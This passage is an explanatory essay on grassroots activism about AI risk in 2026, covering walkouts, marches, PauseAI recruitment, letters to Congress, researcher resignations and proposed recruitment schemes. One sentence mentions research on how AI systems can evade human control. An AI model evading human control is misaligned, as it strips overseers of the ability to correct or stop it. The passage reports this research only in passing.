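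Other events drew people with different concerns. Activists gathered in 50 American cities and college campuses for the October 20 walkout, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and one of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". On December 5, hundreds marched to Downing Street with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, and Pull The Plug. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, data centers and harm to marginalized groups as reasons to come, and does not mention extinction. Some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", so the crowd's concerns were mixed.

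The walkout also relied on existing organizations. Irreplaceable had launched in August, before the warnings, and lists 22 partners, including the Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. As with the sit-ins of 1960, news reached people who already belonged to groups and had experience of protest. That may be why a new organization could hold events in 50 places within three months, and why much of what its supporters wanted had little to do with losing control of AI.

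The number of new members would be a better measure than the size of crowds. PauseAI was receiving about 200 volunteer applications a month by mid-2026, so its figures for October and November would show whether applications jumped. Those figures might not show how many people wanted to join, since da Rui and Fournes wrote that newcomers were already arriving faster than the organization could take them in, though they were asking for money at the time. Similar caution applies to *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a late-November roundup, because the groups wrote most of their own descriptions and nobody independently checked their claims.

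Messages to legislators are harder to add up because each service counts its own, and one letter is a poor guide to the total. On September 30, a user of Resistbot, which lets people contact Congress by text message, created a letter asking for a ban on superintelligence, a compulsory way to shut AI systems down, and limits on data centers' use of land, water and energy. Resistbot's *Push for congressional regulation of AI* shows 135 signers but gives no date for the count.

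Resigning takes the greatest personal sacrifice of any action, and it is also where cause and effect are easiest to confuse. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) treats Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic as the latest catalyst for demands that Congress act. Coxon's resignation therefore helped cause the wave of news rather than resulting from it. Others had left earlier for similar reasons, including Jeffrey Ladish, who spoke to the Berkeley fellows and who quit Anthropic in 2022 to research how AI systems can evade human control. Companies don't usually publish why employees leave, so outsiders learn only of those who choose to announce their reasons, and a year of famous resignations may encourage more people to do so.

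Some campaigners now treat the gap between worry and action as the main problem. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), published by 80,000 Hours, argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. It suggests projects for people who can't change careers. *Memo* (Grace, 2026) proposes a group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is a dire threat to humanity and recruit others, for instance over dinner or by ringing bells in the evening.

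Firebell might also keep a leaderboard of who brought in whom, which Grace suggests as a game. This would give researchers a record of recruitment that the other groups lack, and they could use it to calculate how many new members each recruit brings in. In Walgrave and Wouters' simulation, that number determined whether a chain of invitations died out. If the sign-up form also asked how many members a newcomer already knew, and whether a news story had come first, the record could help show whether one friend is enough to get someone to join.
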